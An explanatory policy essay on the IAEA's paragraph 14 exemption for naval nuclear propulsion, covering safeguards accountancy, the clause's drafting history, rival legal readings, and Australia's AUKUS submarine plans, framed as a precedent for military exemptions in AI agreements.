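# The naval nuclear propulsion exemption, AUKUS, and the lessons for military exemptions in AI agreements

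## What are nuclear safeguards, and why do submarines strain them?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts them on all its peaceful nuclear material. The standard agreement's one military exception, paragraph 14, lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than a nuclear explosive, which in practice means a submarine reactor. No state has completed the procedure, but Australia, Brazil and South Korea now have submarine plans that would need it. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would face a similar problem if it exempted military systems, and its drafters could learn from the experience with paragraph 14.

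### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. (India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.) The nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament and not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. The other members give up nuclear weapons but keep the right to civilian nuclear technology.

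In Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. In Article III, they agree to let the IAEA check that they keep this promise. Article II does not forbid non-explosive military uses of uranium, such as submarine reactors. Article III applies safeguards to material in "peaceful" nuclear activities, and powering a military submarine is hardly peaceful. According to Rockwood (2021), in *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal*, the word "peaceful" was a concession to states that were interested in nuclear submarines in the late 1960s. Rockwood, who spent 28 years at the IAEA and headed the non-proliferation section of its legal office, adds that nobody meant the word to exempt military material from safeguards automatically.

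The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty to accept inspection. Each has a voluntary agreement under which the IAEA chooses facilities to inspect from a list the state draws up. Their navies have operated nuclear submarines since the 1950s without inspection, so the difficulty arises only when a non-nuclear-weapon state wants nuclear submarines too.

### How inspectors keep track of uranium

A non-nuclear-weapon state carries out Article III by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA reported that 182 states had one in force at the end of 2024. Nearly all of these agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model text the IAEA issued in 1972. Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make a nuclear explosive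 "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors can establish diversion if material is missing and the state cannot explain its use, even if they have not found where a bomb is being made.

The work starts with a declaration. As the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* describes it, a state reports the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material and what the material is for, and the agency then checks the report independently. The main tool for this is material accountancy, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The state divides its nuclear plants into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and for each zone the operator measures what comes in and what goes out, and from time to time counts what is there. The basic sum is

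material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg, so if the count finds 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Theft, measurement error or powder stuck in the pipes could explain the gap, so the IAEA states the figure with its limits of accuracy and checks whether measurement errors could account for it. A plant that handles gas or powder will nearly always show some gap. A reactor's fuel is easier to account for because it comes as separate assemblies that an inspector can count and test.

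Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. They may put a camera over a pond of spent fuel or a seal on part of a reactor, and if nobody has broken the seal, they can rely on their last measurement without repeating it. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. It guards against some fairly simple tricks listed in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), such as swapping real fuel assemblies for dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

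Accountancy misses material that a state never declared. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that some states with comprehensive agreements, the worst case being Iraq, had hidden nuclear activities at places its inspectors did not visit. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text dates from 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into more places. Acceptance is voluntary, and 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol in force in 2024.

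Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, worded according to how much the agency could examine. For a state without the protocol, the best available conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state with the protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material did, once it has completed a wider evaluation and found no sign of hidden nuclear work. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others. Ukraine did not receive it because conditions outside its control keep inspectors from some of its declared material, though the agency found nothing there that would raise a proliferation concern. A state can therefore lose the broader conclusion through lack of access alone,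 which bears directly on submarines.

### Who inspects and who decides

The IAEA's Secretariat, its professional staff under Director General Rafael Grossi, negotiates the details of safeguards with each state, sends the inspectors and draws the yearly conclusions. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, makes the political decisions. Under the model agreement, the Board can call on a state to take urgent action. It can also report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

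That is a lower standard than proof of diversion, and the Board applied it to Iran in 2026. Iran had kept inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. On 1 September 2026, the Secretariat reported that it could not verify the status of those facilities or of the material in them. Eight days later, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and since both can veto Council action, the Council will probably do nothing. The Secretariat had made a technical finding, and the governments on the Board voted on it along political lines. One question AUKUS has raised is whether the Secretariat or the governments should handle a submarine arrangement.

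### Enrichment, quantities and time

The risk posed by a missing kilogram of uranium depends mostly on its enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235 in it. Uranium-235 splits readily and can keep a chain reaction going. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent of it, and most power stations use fuel of 3 to 5 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and the upper part of that range, from 5 to just under 20 per cent, is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more is highly enriched uranium (HEU). The IAEA classes HEU as "direct use" material because a state could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent or more.

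These percentages understate how close enriched uranium is to weapons grade. Most of the work comes at the start, when the plant has to separate a little uranium-235 from a large mass of uranium-238. By the time uranium reaches 20 per cent, the plant has done roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90. HALEU therefore counts legally as low-enriched uranium even though most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is already done.

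To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material matters and how quickly it must detect the loss. It measures the amount against the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is a planning figure that allows for losses in manufacture. The deadline for detection is based on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming it had already built the workshops and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts. Under the rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time, though the agency may accept a longer detection time where it has found no undeclared activities. The table lists the glossary's quantities and conversion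 times alongside the agency's traditional timeliness goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| HEU, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
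| Plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The uranium figures cover only the uranium-235, so the total mass of a significant quantity depends on the enrichment. It is about 27 kg of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment, about 380 kg at just under 20 per cent, and nearly 1,700 kg at the 4.5 per cent of ordinary power-station fuel.

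### Why a submarine is a hard case

Much of the world's naval fuel is at the top of that range, partly because a submarine's reactor has to fit inside a narrow hull. Neutrons are more likely to escape from a small core before splitting another nucleus, so designers raise the share of uranium-235 to make up for the loss. Fitting more uranium-235 into the same space also makes the core last longer, which matters because refuelling a submarine can mean cutting the hull open and keeping the boat in dock for a long time. A fresh core of this kind would be too reactive by itself, so designers add neutron-absorbing material that burns away as the fuel does.

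The American and British navies use the most highly enriched fuel. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026) puts it at about 93 to 97.3 per cent uranium-235, in sealed cores meant to last the life of the boat. France runs its submarines on LEU and refuels them, and Brazil also plans to use LEU. High enrichment is therefore a choice with military advantages, and it determines which row of the table the fuel belongs in.

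If the same uranium were in a civilian research reactor, an inspector would count the fuel assemblies, measure some of them, seal what could be sealed and return within one to three months. Hardly any of this works on a submarine. The boat may be away for months, and the navy will not disclose where it is. A camera that transmitted images to inspectors would help an enemy find it. Once the reactor has run, its fuel counts as irradiated and the goal is to detect any diversion within three months, but a single long patrol could last that long.

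The problem remains when the boat is in port, because the fuel itself is secret. The measurements needed for accountancy would reveal the fuel's composition and layout, which would help a rival navy work out how much power the reactor produces and how long it can run. Rockwood notes that the IAEA has no authority in such an arrangement to demand information that the state considers classified, so it cannot insist on these measurements. Outsiders also cannot be sure of the conversion time, because a fresh HEU core might take days or weeks to turn into bomb parts, depending on its chemical form, which the navy does not publish.

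The IAEA also could not truthfully report in its yearly conclusion that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful activities, because fuel driving a warship is not. Rockwood asked in 2021 whether the agency could still draw the broader conclusion for such a state or would have to reword it. The rules allow a submarine programme to create a gap in inspectors' knowledge, whereas Iran's refusal to give them access is a breach.

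This hardly mattered for half a century. Only Canada had invoked paragraph 14, in the late 1980s, and it gave up its submarine project before reaching an arrangement with the IAEA. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, under which Australia is to get submarines fuelled with weapons-grade uranium, and the agency had to start working out terms that nobody had written before. Those talks were still going on in June 2026, Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna told the Board in its statement on *Agenda item 5(c)*. Other states will inevitably cite the result as a precedent, as Rockwood warned at the start.

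## What does paragraph 14 say, and why was it written?

Paragraph 14 takes up about half a page of the model safeguards agreement. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement has a matching article, according to Mayhew (2023) in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*. The paragraph covers "non-proscribed military activity", which means any military use except explosives, and never mentions submarines. The use must also be nuclear, so paragraph 14 does not cover the depleted uranium that armies put into armour-piercing shells and tank armour for its density, according to Rockwood (2017) in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*.

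### The procedure

The state must first inform the IAEA of the activity and show that the military use will not break an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. Such promises often came with imported uranium or equipment. Under older agreements, the IAEA safeguarded particular reactors or fuel shipments, and the recipient pledged not to put them to military use. Rockwood reads paragraph 14 as upholding these pledges even where a comprehensive agreement has since suspended the older agreement. A state that bought uranium on those terms therefore cannot use it in a submarine. The condition covers only promises backed by IAEA safeguards, so it excludes private pledges between buyer and seller, though these still bind both parties.

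The state must also promise not to use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off. Article II of the treaty already forbids that at all times, so the promise adds little in law, but it puts the state's commitment on record for a particular batch of uranium.

Next, the state and the IAEA make an arrangement that suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The arrangement must specify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. Safeguards apply again as soon as the state returns the material to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports of it.

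The last part of paragraph 14 limits what the IAEA can negotiate. The agency must give its agreement "as promptly as possible". That agreement covers timing, procedure, reporting "etc.". It may not involve approval or classified knowledge of the military activity, or "relate to the use of the ...".

The IAEA therefore has a say over the terms of the arrangement but not over whether the state should have nuclear submarines. It could hold out for a report every three months, for instance, but could not refuse an arrangement because it thought the country did not need the submarines or that they would alarm the neighbours. The state has its own reason to settle, because ordinary safeguards stay in place until there is an arrangement. Paragraph 14 sets no deadline and no default terms if the two sides fail to agree. Elsewhere, the model agreement lets either party take most disputes about its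 interpretation to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. No state has completed the paragraph 14 procedure, so nobody knows whether a failed negotiation would count as such a dispute.

### How it differs from the other exits

Material can leave safeguards in several other ways, and the model agreement treats them quite differently.

| Provision | When it applies | Limit on quantity | Role of the IAEA | Do safeguards resume? |
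|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 11, termination | The material is used up, too diluted to matter or practically irrecoverable | None | Determines that this is so | No |
| Paragraph 13, termination | Non-nuclear use, such as alloys or ceramics | None | Agrees the circumstances with the state | No, once the two agree the material is irrecoverable |
| Paragraph 36, exemption | Gram quantities in instruments; plutonium with more than 80 per cent plutonium-238; recoverable material in non-nuclear use | Grams for instruments, otherwise none | Must exempt on request | Yes, if the state processes or stores it with safeguarded material |
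| Paragraph 37, exemption | Any small holding | 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium by a weighted count; larger amounts of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium | Must exempt on request | Yes, as above |
| Paragraph 14, non-application | Military use other than an explosive | None | Agrees the terms, but cannot judge the use | Yes, on return to peaceful use |

The weighted count in paragraph 37 shows how cautious the drafters were about small amounts. For uranium at 20 per cent enrichment or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20 per cent, but above the level of natural uranium, the sum is

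counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment².

The two rules give the same answer at 20 per cent enrichment, and below that each kilogram counts for much less as enrichment drops. A state could exempt about 99 kg of power-station fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, but only about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 93 per cent, around one twenty-fifth of a significant quantity. Rauf (2022), in *IAEA Safeguards*, puts the fuel in one Australian submarine at 200 to 250 kg of HEU, roughly two hundred times the cap.

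Material can safely leave safeguards if nobody can recover it or if there is too little for a bomb, as with a kilogram of HEU. Neither is true of a submarine core. Under paragraph 14, the material is protected instead by the state's promise and whatever the arrangement contains. To mark the difference, lawyers use "withdrawal" for paragraph 14 and "exemption" for paragraphs 36 and 37, though in public debate nearly everyone calls both an exemption.

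### Which activities count as military?

A country that makes its own submarine fuel converts uranium into a gas, enriches it, turns it into fuel elements, ships these to a naval yard, stores them and loads them into a reactor. All these steps serve the navy, but if they all counted as military activity, the country could run an enrichment plant without inspectors and stockpile weapons-grade uranium there.

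According to Rockwood, the drafters agreed that transport and storage are peaceful activities, and so are processes that "merely change the chemical or isotopic composition" of nuclear material, such as enrichment and reprocessing. They did not put this understanding into the text. The IAEA repeated it in an August 1987 letter answering Rauf, who was then co-writing a study of Canada's submarine plans. The agency said that enrichment or reprocessing for a naval programme would stay under safeguards. It added that "non-proscribed military activity" had no formal definition and that the drafters had favoured a narrow reading.

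It is less clear whether fuel fabrication must stay under safeguards. Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, includes it among the steps that must stay under full safeguards in *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval "Loophole" and the AUKUS Proposal* (2021), arguing that a plant which merely processes material for a military use is not itself exempt. But the understanding that Rockwood quotes does not mention fabrication, and a fuel factory, besides changing the uranium's composition, gives the fuel the shape and layout that a navy wants to hide. Rockwood warns only that the IAEA's lack of access to classified information will make it difficult to fix the exact point late in the fuel cycle at which material is withdrawn from safeguards.

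A navy could argue that fuel becomes military as soon as its design is secret. Carlson's position fits the wording better, since fuel on a factory floor is not yet "in" a military activity. But it would mean inspecting objects that inspectors are not allowed to see properly. A country such as Brazil, which intends to make its own fuel, cannot ignore this question, though Australia can because it has said it does not plan to make any.

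Land-based prototype reactors raise a similar problem. Navies usually test a submarine reactor ashore first, but paragraph 14 does not mention these prototypes. Article 13 of the agreement covering Brazil includes them. Rockwood argues that even under Article 13, the state must declare a prototype as a reactor and can restrict inspectors' access only after agreeing on special procedures with the IAEA.

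The rules for interpreting treaties determine how much weight an unwritten understanding carries. Rockwood explains that the ordinary meaning of the words comes first, read in context and in light of the agreement's purpose. The negotiating history can confirm that meaning, or settle it where the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. "In such an activity" is ambiguous enough for the history to matter, but outsiders have had trouble checking that history. Rauf complained in 2022 that the IAEA still restricted the committee's records after fifty years and had not answered a request to see them. The following year, Mayhew used documents that the agency's archive had supplied.

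### When does the exemption start and end?

On one view, military fuel never enters safeguards. Article III of the treaty covers only peaceful activities, so a reactor core passed directly from one navy to another would remain outside the system, and the recipient would not need paragraph 14. Canada considered such a "military-to-military" transfer in the 1980s.

Carlson and Rockwood both reject this view, but for different reasons. Carlson concedes that the treaty, read literally, could permit states to supply military material outside safeguards, but rejects that reading because it would defeat the treaty's purpose. Rockwood relies on the safeguards agreement itself. Under paragraph 34(c), material that is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, or that comes from a later stage of the fuel cycle, falls under the full safeguards procedures when a state produces or imports it. Paragraph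 34(c) has no exception for any purpose, although the neighbouring rules on less refined uranium make one for non-nuclear purposes. The state must also notify the IAEA in advance of imports above a small threshold, which is a little over a kilogram for weapons-grade uranium, and this rule has no military exception either.

The committee's records support Rockwood's reading. The negotiators agreed that the IAEA should be consulted about any permitted military use, "whether or not the material was initially under safeguards". They changed the Secretariat's draft so that nobody could infer that material assigned to a navy at the moment of production would escape this requirement. In 2017 Rockwood wrote only that this conclusion "may be argued". By 2021, after the AUKUS announcement, Rockwood was calling the opposite reading "manifestly absurd and unreasonable". The argument had changed little,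 but the prospect of a real transfer had made the question more important. The IAEA had also set a precedent outside the naval field in 1993, when it told North Korea that a site's military connections did not automatically put it off limits.

Paragraph 34(c) seems to answer the objection that paragraph 14 covers only material "required to be safeguarded", and so excludes fuel that was never in peaceful use. Under 34(c), that requirement begins when the fuel is imported. Rockwood therefore has the better argument on this point, without needing to appeal to the treaty's general purpose.

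If the fuel does come under safeguards first, the arrangement has to specify when it leaves them. The words "only while" favour a late withdrawal, and the Secretariat told Canada it wanted withdrawal to come as late as possible. That could mean when the navy loads the fuel, first starts the reactor or commissions the boat. For a submarine delivered with its fuel already inside, safeguards might last only a few hours on paper. That would still be useful, because the fuel would be entered in the country's nuclear material records and the country would have to account for it later. Rockwood also points out that some transport and storage of the vessel is inevitable. The drafters regarded both as peaceful, so the arrangement will have to cover a fuelled submarine that is being moved or stored.

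The model agreement is also vague about when the exemption ends, because it does not define "peaceful nuclear activity". According to Rockwood, the drafters agreed that transporting, storing and reprocessing withdrawn material would count, so a used core in a storage pond is clearly back under safeguards. It is less clear whether safeguards apply to a used core inside a retired submarine that is waiting for the navy to dismantle it. Paragraph 14 sets no maximum period for the exemption, and Carlson expects the Australian boats to run for around 30 years on one core.

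The material might also never return to safeguards, because the state can export it. The state must tell the IAEA about the export, but paragraph 14 does not require safeguards at the destination. Article III of the treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes without safeguards, but it is debatable whether this covers the sale of a fuelled submarine from one navy to another. Rockwood proposes that the state promise, in its arrangement with the IAEA, to transfer withdrawn material only where safeguards will apply to it.

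### What may the IAEA still check?

Paragraph 14 entitles the IAEA to know the composition of the fuel but denies it classified knowledge of the military activity, and the composition includes the enrichment, which a navy may well classify. Rockwood considers the agency clearly entitled to know the quantity and composition before the fuel is withdrawn from safeguards. After that, the requirement that the agency be "kept informed" could mean regular reports or only a notice when something changes. Since the paragraph requires only the "total" quantity, a state might give one figure for its whole fleet. Rockwood suggests judging the reports by whether they let the IAEA keep a running balance that it could verify when the fuel returns to safeguards. A single fleet-wide figure would make that difficult once boats retired at different times.

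Carlson is less strict about declaring quantities when the fuel stays sealed in the reactor. The supplier could then declare nominal figures that nobody would verify, as long as inspectors could be sure that nobody had removed the fuel.

Whether inspectors may do anything beyond reading reports is more contentious. Paragraph 14 suspends "the safeguards provided for in the Agreement", which Carlson takes to mean the routine measures. The ban on nuclear weapons stays in force throughout, so the IAEA still needs some assurance that the state is complying, and the IAEA and the state could agree to apply normal safeguards as far as secrecy allows. Carlson adds that a state cannot make information secret simply by calling it military. Rockwood reaches much the same view because the list of subjects ends in "etc.", which Rockwood reads as leaving the list open-ended. In 2017, Rockwood recommended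 that an arrangement contain explicit provisions on verification.

The wording varies between agreements. The standard text that states sign replaces paragraph 14's "etc." with "inter alia", which also leaves the list open. Article 13 of the agreement covering Brazil has neither term and limits the arrangement to "such matters as" timing, procedure and reporting. Rockwood calls this wording somewhat more prescriptive, and Brazil could use it to argue for fewer checks than Australia accepts.

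The obvious objection to Carlson's reading is that paragraph 14 bars the arrangement from "relat[ing] to the use" of the material, and a state could say that confirming the fuel is still in the reactor is a check on its use. One could reply that use covers how hard the reactor runs but not whether the fuel is still on board. That distinction seems reasonable, but the state would have to accept it. Extra verification therefore looks lawful when the state consents, but the IAEA has no clear power to impose it. The agency's main leverage is that no fuel can leave safeguards until it has agreed to an arrangement.

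The Additional Protocol may still apply during the suspension, since it is a separate instrument from "the Agreement". Several of its duties don't distinguish between civil and naval work, including, according to Rockwood, the duties to report fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. In 2021 Rockwood raised two questions that paragraph 14 does not resolve: whether a state would try to suspend some of these duties too, and how the IAEA could then look for undeclared activities.

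### Why the treaty covers only "peaceful" activities

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly led the treaty negotiations in Geneva. According to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State, a Soviet compromise of 1 September 1967 would have non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards to prevent diversion "from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons". The final safeguards article, Article III, kept that phrase, which does not cover military uses other than weapons.

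Leaving naval reactors out of the treaty suited many governments, as Moltz (1998) recounts in *Closing the NPT Loophole on Exports of Naval Propulsion Reactors*. Italy and the Netherlands insisted on being free to develop nuclear propulsion. Britain already had nuclear submarines and feared that limits on the reactor trade would cut it off from American technology and fuel. Other countries did not want to give the IAEA more power over their industries when the nuclear-weapon states would escape inspection. The nuclear-weapon states did not want rules that might bring inspectors into their naval fuel plants. The IAEA was also reluctant, because it doubted that it could get reliable access to military sites. Moltz adds that the omission let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their own submarines free of inspection without writing another privilege for themselves into the text.

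Moltz's account, that the gap was meant for merchant ships and navies later exploited it, is doubtful, because a nuclear merchant ship is a peaceful use and can stay under safeguards. Germany and Japan each built one, the *Otto Hahn* and the *Mutsu*, and according to Rockwood neither country needed a special arrangement with the IAEA. Limiting safeguards to peaceful activities helps only a government that has military vessels in mind. The Netherlands was interested in attack submarines, and Italy in a nuclear-powered naval transport.

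Accounts differ on who pressed hardest for the exemption. IDN (2025), a news service, names Italy and Germany as the main movers, both in the treaty talks of 1967 and 1968 and when the IAEA's committee later wrote paragraph 14. Both accounts name Italy, so its role is fairly well established, but the second country remains uncertain. Rauf doubts the whole story and wants a reliable document showing that the negotiators discussed leaving naval propulsion outside safeguards. The UN library in Geneva seemed to have misplaced its negotiating record when Rauf last looked, and the standard unofficial history, by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, gives little insight.

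Such a document would improve our knowledge of the history more than it would change the law. Mayhew concludes from the wording of Articles II and III alone that the treaty permits naval reactors at any level of enrichment, with domestic or imported fuel. Rauf also objects that the treaty's members cannot be said to have accepted paragraph 14, because the treaty's review conferences apparently never endorsed the model agreement. But members accepted the paragraph individually by signing safeguards agreements that contain it. Australia's agreement entered into force on 10 July 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Australia and the Agency* (1974).

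### How the committee wrote the clause

The treaty left the details of inspection to the IAEA. In 1970 the agency's Board of Governors set up Committee 22, open to every member, to write the model agreement. Some delegations arrived wanting less inspection in general. The *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* (1970), dated 17 June, contains Australia's instructions. It criticises the existing system for following even small quantities of material "for all time", warns that its costs could become extremely high, and urges the committee to apply that system only as far as the treaty's aims required.

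The committee first had to settle whether the IAEA could legally be involved with material that might later go to a navy, because the agency's Statute has a rule against furthering "any military purpose". According to Carlson, the Director General advised that the Statute did allow the agency to verify that nothing was going into nuclear explosives. Mayhew explains that the military-purpose rule applies to materials and help that the IAEA itself provides, whereas treaty safeguards rest on a separate power to apply safeguards when the parties to an agreement ask for them. That power has no such restriction.

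Rauf nevertheless writes that the drafters seem to have been "blissfully unaware" of a tension with the Statute. Carlson's evidence suggests they were aware of it, since it was the first issue they considered. Rauf also argues that the IAEA might further a military purpose by releasing fuel to a navy. On Mayhew's reading, that would not breach the Statute either, because the agency would not have supplied the fuel.

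The Director General's first draft would have required the Board to approve each arrangement. The committee resisted, for reasons Mayhew found in its papers. Naval propulsion was lawful under the treaty, so members thought arrangements should be made quickly. They also thought no country should be able to block one because it disliked the use. Paragraph 14 therefore says "as promptly as possible" and limits what the IAEA's agreement may cover.

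Carlson quotes an American history of the negotiations, according to which both the delegates and the Secretariat also feared that withdrawals "could become a loophole allowing use for nuclear explosive purposes". They tried to keep the suspension as narrow as possible and to get as much information as secrecy allowed. This is why paragraph 14 includes the words "only while", requires reports on quantity and composition, and provides for the return to safeguards.

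The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency finished that history in 1984, classified it and released it in 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Rauf discounts it as the work of one member state, which is a fair caution, but Rockwood and Mayhew cite the committee's own documents, and their accounts are compatible with the agency's history. The drafters wanted to protect military secrets and prevent diversion. They wrote both aims into the paragraph and, because they had no submarine programme to consider, did not have to decide which should prevail when the two conflict.

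### Australia's question in 1978

Australia was the first country to ask how the procedure would work in practice. In 1978 it asked the Director General to confirm that any non-explosive military use of nuclear material would come before the Board. Carlson explains that Australia asked as a uranium exporter and had no plans for nuclear submarines at the time.

In its reply, the Secretariat took the view that it had to report to the Board any use of paragraph 14 that came to its knowledge, any notice from a state, any arrangement and any breach of the procedure. The Board would "take the appropriate action" in each case. According to Rockwood, the Director General sent both letters to the Board on 3 July 1978.

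This ruled out a private deal between the Secretariat and a state. It did not settle whether "appropriate action" includes approval, which the committee had left out of the text, and lawyers still disagree. The letter has limited force because it records how the Secretariat understood the paragraph without amending it. In 1978 Australia wanted to be sure that the Board would be told about other countries' naval fuel, but after 2021 the fuel in question was Australia's own.

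### Is it a loophole or a right?

Critics have called paragraph 14 a loophole for decades. In a passage that Moltz quotes, David Fischer, a former senior IAEA official, recalled that people at the time generally recognised "a serious loophole" in the treaty's safeguards. Rauf was still using the word in 2026. The word is fair in the sense that a cheat could exploit the paragraph, and by the American account the drafters worried about exactly that. But the gap was not an oversight, because the drafters discussed military uses at length and gave them a paragraph of their own.

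Rockwood and Carlson accept that the danger of diversion is real, but both believe a well-drafted arrangement could make the exemption safe. Rockwood warns that a careless arrangement could create a loophole and give cover for diversion, and that automatically excluding military material would create an enormous one. Carlson thinks the loophole is narrower than many critics suppose. Rauf does not trust a single state and the Secretariat to write the arrangement, and would have all interested IAEA members first define the paragraph's terms and then consider closing the loophole "for good".

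Paragraph 14 refers only to a state's "discretion", and the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the treaty is to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A government that claims a right to naval reactors therefore has to rely on the absence of a ban or argue that propulsion is peaceful. Supporters of naval programmes still prefer to speak of a right, and their best evidence is the committee's refusal to let other countries block an arrangement because they disliked the intended use.

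Argentina and Brazil took the second course in 1991. In a bilateral agreement that Rockwood quotes, they declared that nothing in it limited their right to nuclear propulsion, including for submarines, "since propulsion is a peaceful application of nuclear energy". But as Carlson points out, if propulsion is peaceful, the fuel should stay under ordinary safeguards. If it is not peaceful, safeguards can be suspended, but the right is then only the absence of a prohibition. Logically, a state should have to choose between these positions. Article 13, with its "special procedures" for fuel that supposedly never leaves safeguards, comes close to letting Brazil call propulsion peaceful and still avoid ordinary safeguards.

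## How does Australia plan to use the exemption?

Australia plans to use the exemption openly. It has told the IAEA that Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, its version of paragraph 14, applies to its submarine programme, as do the rest of the agreement and the Additional Protocol. It also plans to buy its reactors already fuelled and sealed, so questions about naval enrichment plants and fuel factories hardly arise. Its negotiation with the IAEA mainly covers the decades between the fuel's arrival in Australia and the storage of the used core.

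### The submarines and their dates

On 15 September 2021 the three AUKUS governments told Grossi that they would spend 18 months working out how Australia could acquire nuclear-powered submarines armed only with conventional weapons. According to Grossi's account to the Board, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024), the IAEA reminded all three in November of what they would have to report. Australia, for instance, had to give the IAEA design information for any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one.

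The partners announced their plan, which they call the optimal pathway, in March 2023. Australian sailors and engineers first train by working on American and British submarines, some of which will rotate through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth, from 2027. In the early 2030s Australia will start buying Virginia-class attack submarines from the United States. It will also build submarines in South Australia, for delivery from the early 2040s. These will belong to a new class, the SSN-AUKUS, which has a British design and uses technology from all three countries. Australia plans eventually to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones.

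The rotations need no Article 14 arrangement, because Australia never takes over the fuel. Four American submarines will take part and stay under American command (AFP, *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*, Space War). The first will be the USS *Colorado* (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The partners told the IAEA before a Virginia-class submarine came to Stirling for maintenance in October 2025. They also assured the agency's Board that Australians would do no nuclear or radiological work on board or ashore (Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*).

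The schedule changed on 30 May 2026, when the three defence ministers met in Singapore. Australia had expected two second-hand Virginia-class boats and, reportedly, at least one new one. It will now take three second-hand boats. The table is based on a comparison by the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney.

| Date | Plan of March 2023 | Plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | American and British boats begin rotating through HMAS Stirling | Same |
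| 2032 | Second-hand Virginia-class boat | Same |
| 2035 | Second-hand Virginia-class boat | Same |
| 2038 | New Virginia-class boat | Second-hand Virginia-class boat |
| Early 2040s onwards | SSN-AUKUS boats, built in Australia | Same, with five planned |
| 2041 and 2044 | Option to buy two more new Virginia-class boats | Same |

The US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* says the change would simplify supply and maintenance and save money. It does not mention that the change also affects safeguards. A new Virginia-class boat should serve for 33 years, but a second-hand one would have about 23 left, so its fuel would be outside safeguards for less time than the roughly 30 years Carlson expected. The fuel would also already be irradiated when it arrived, so turning it into a weapon would take longer.

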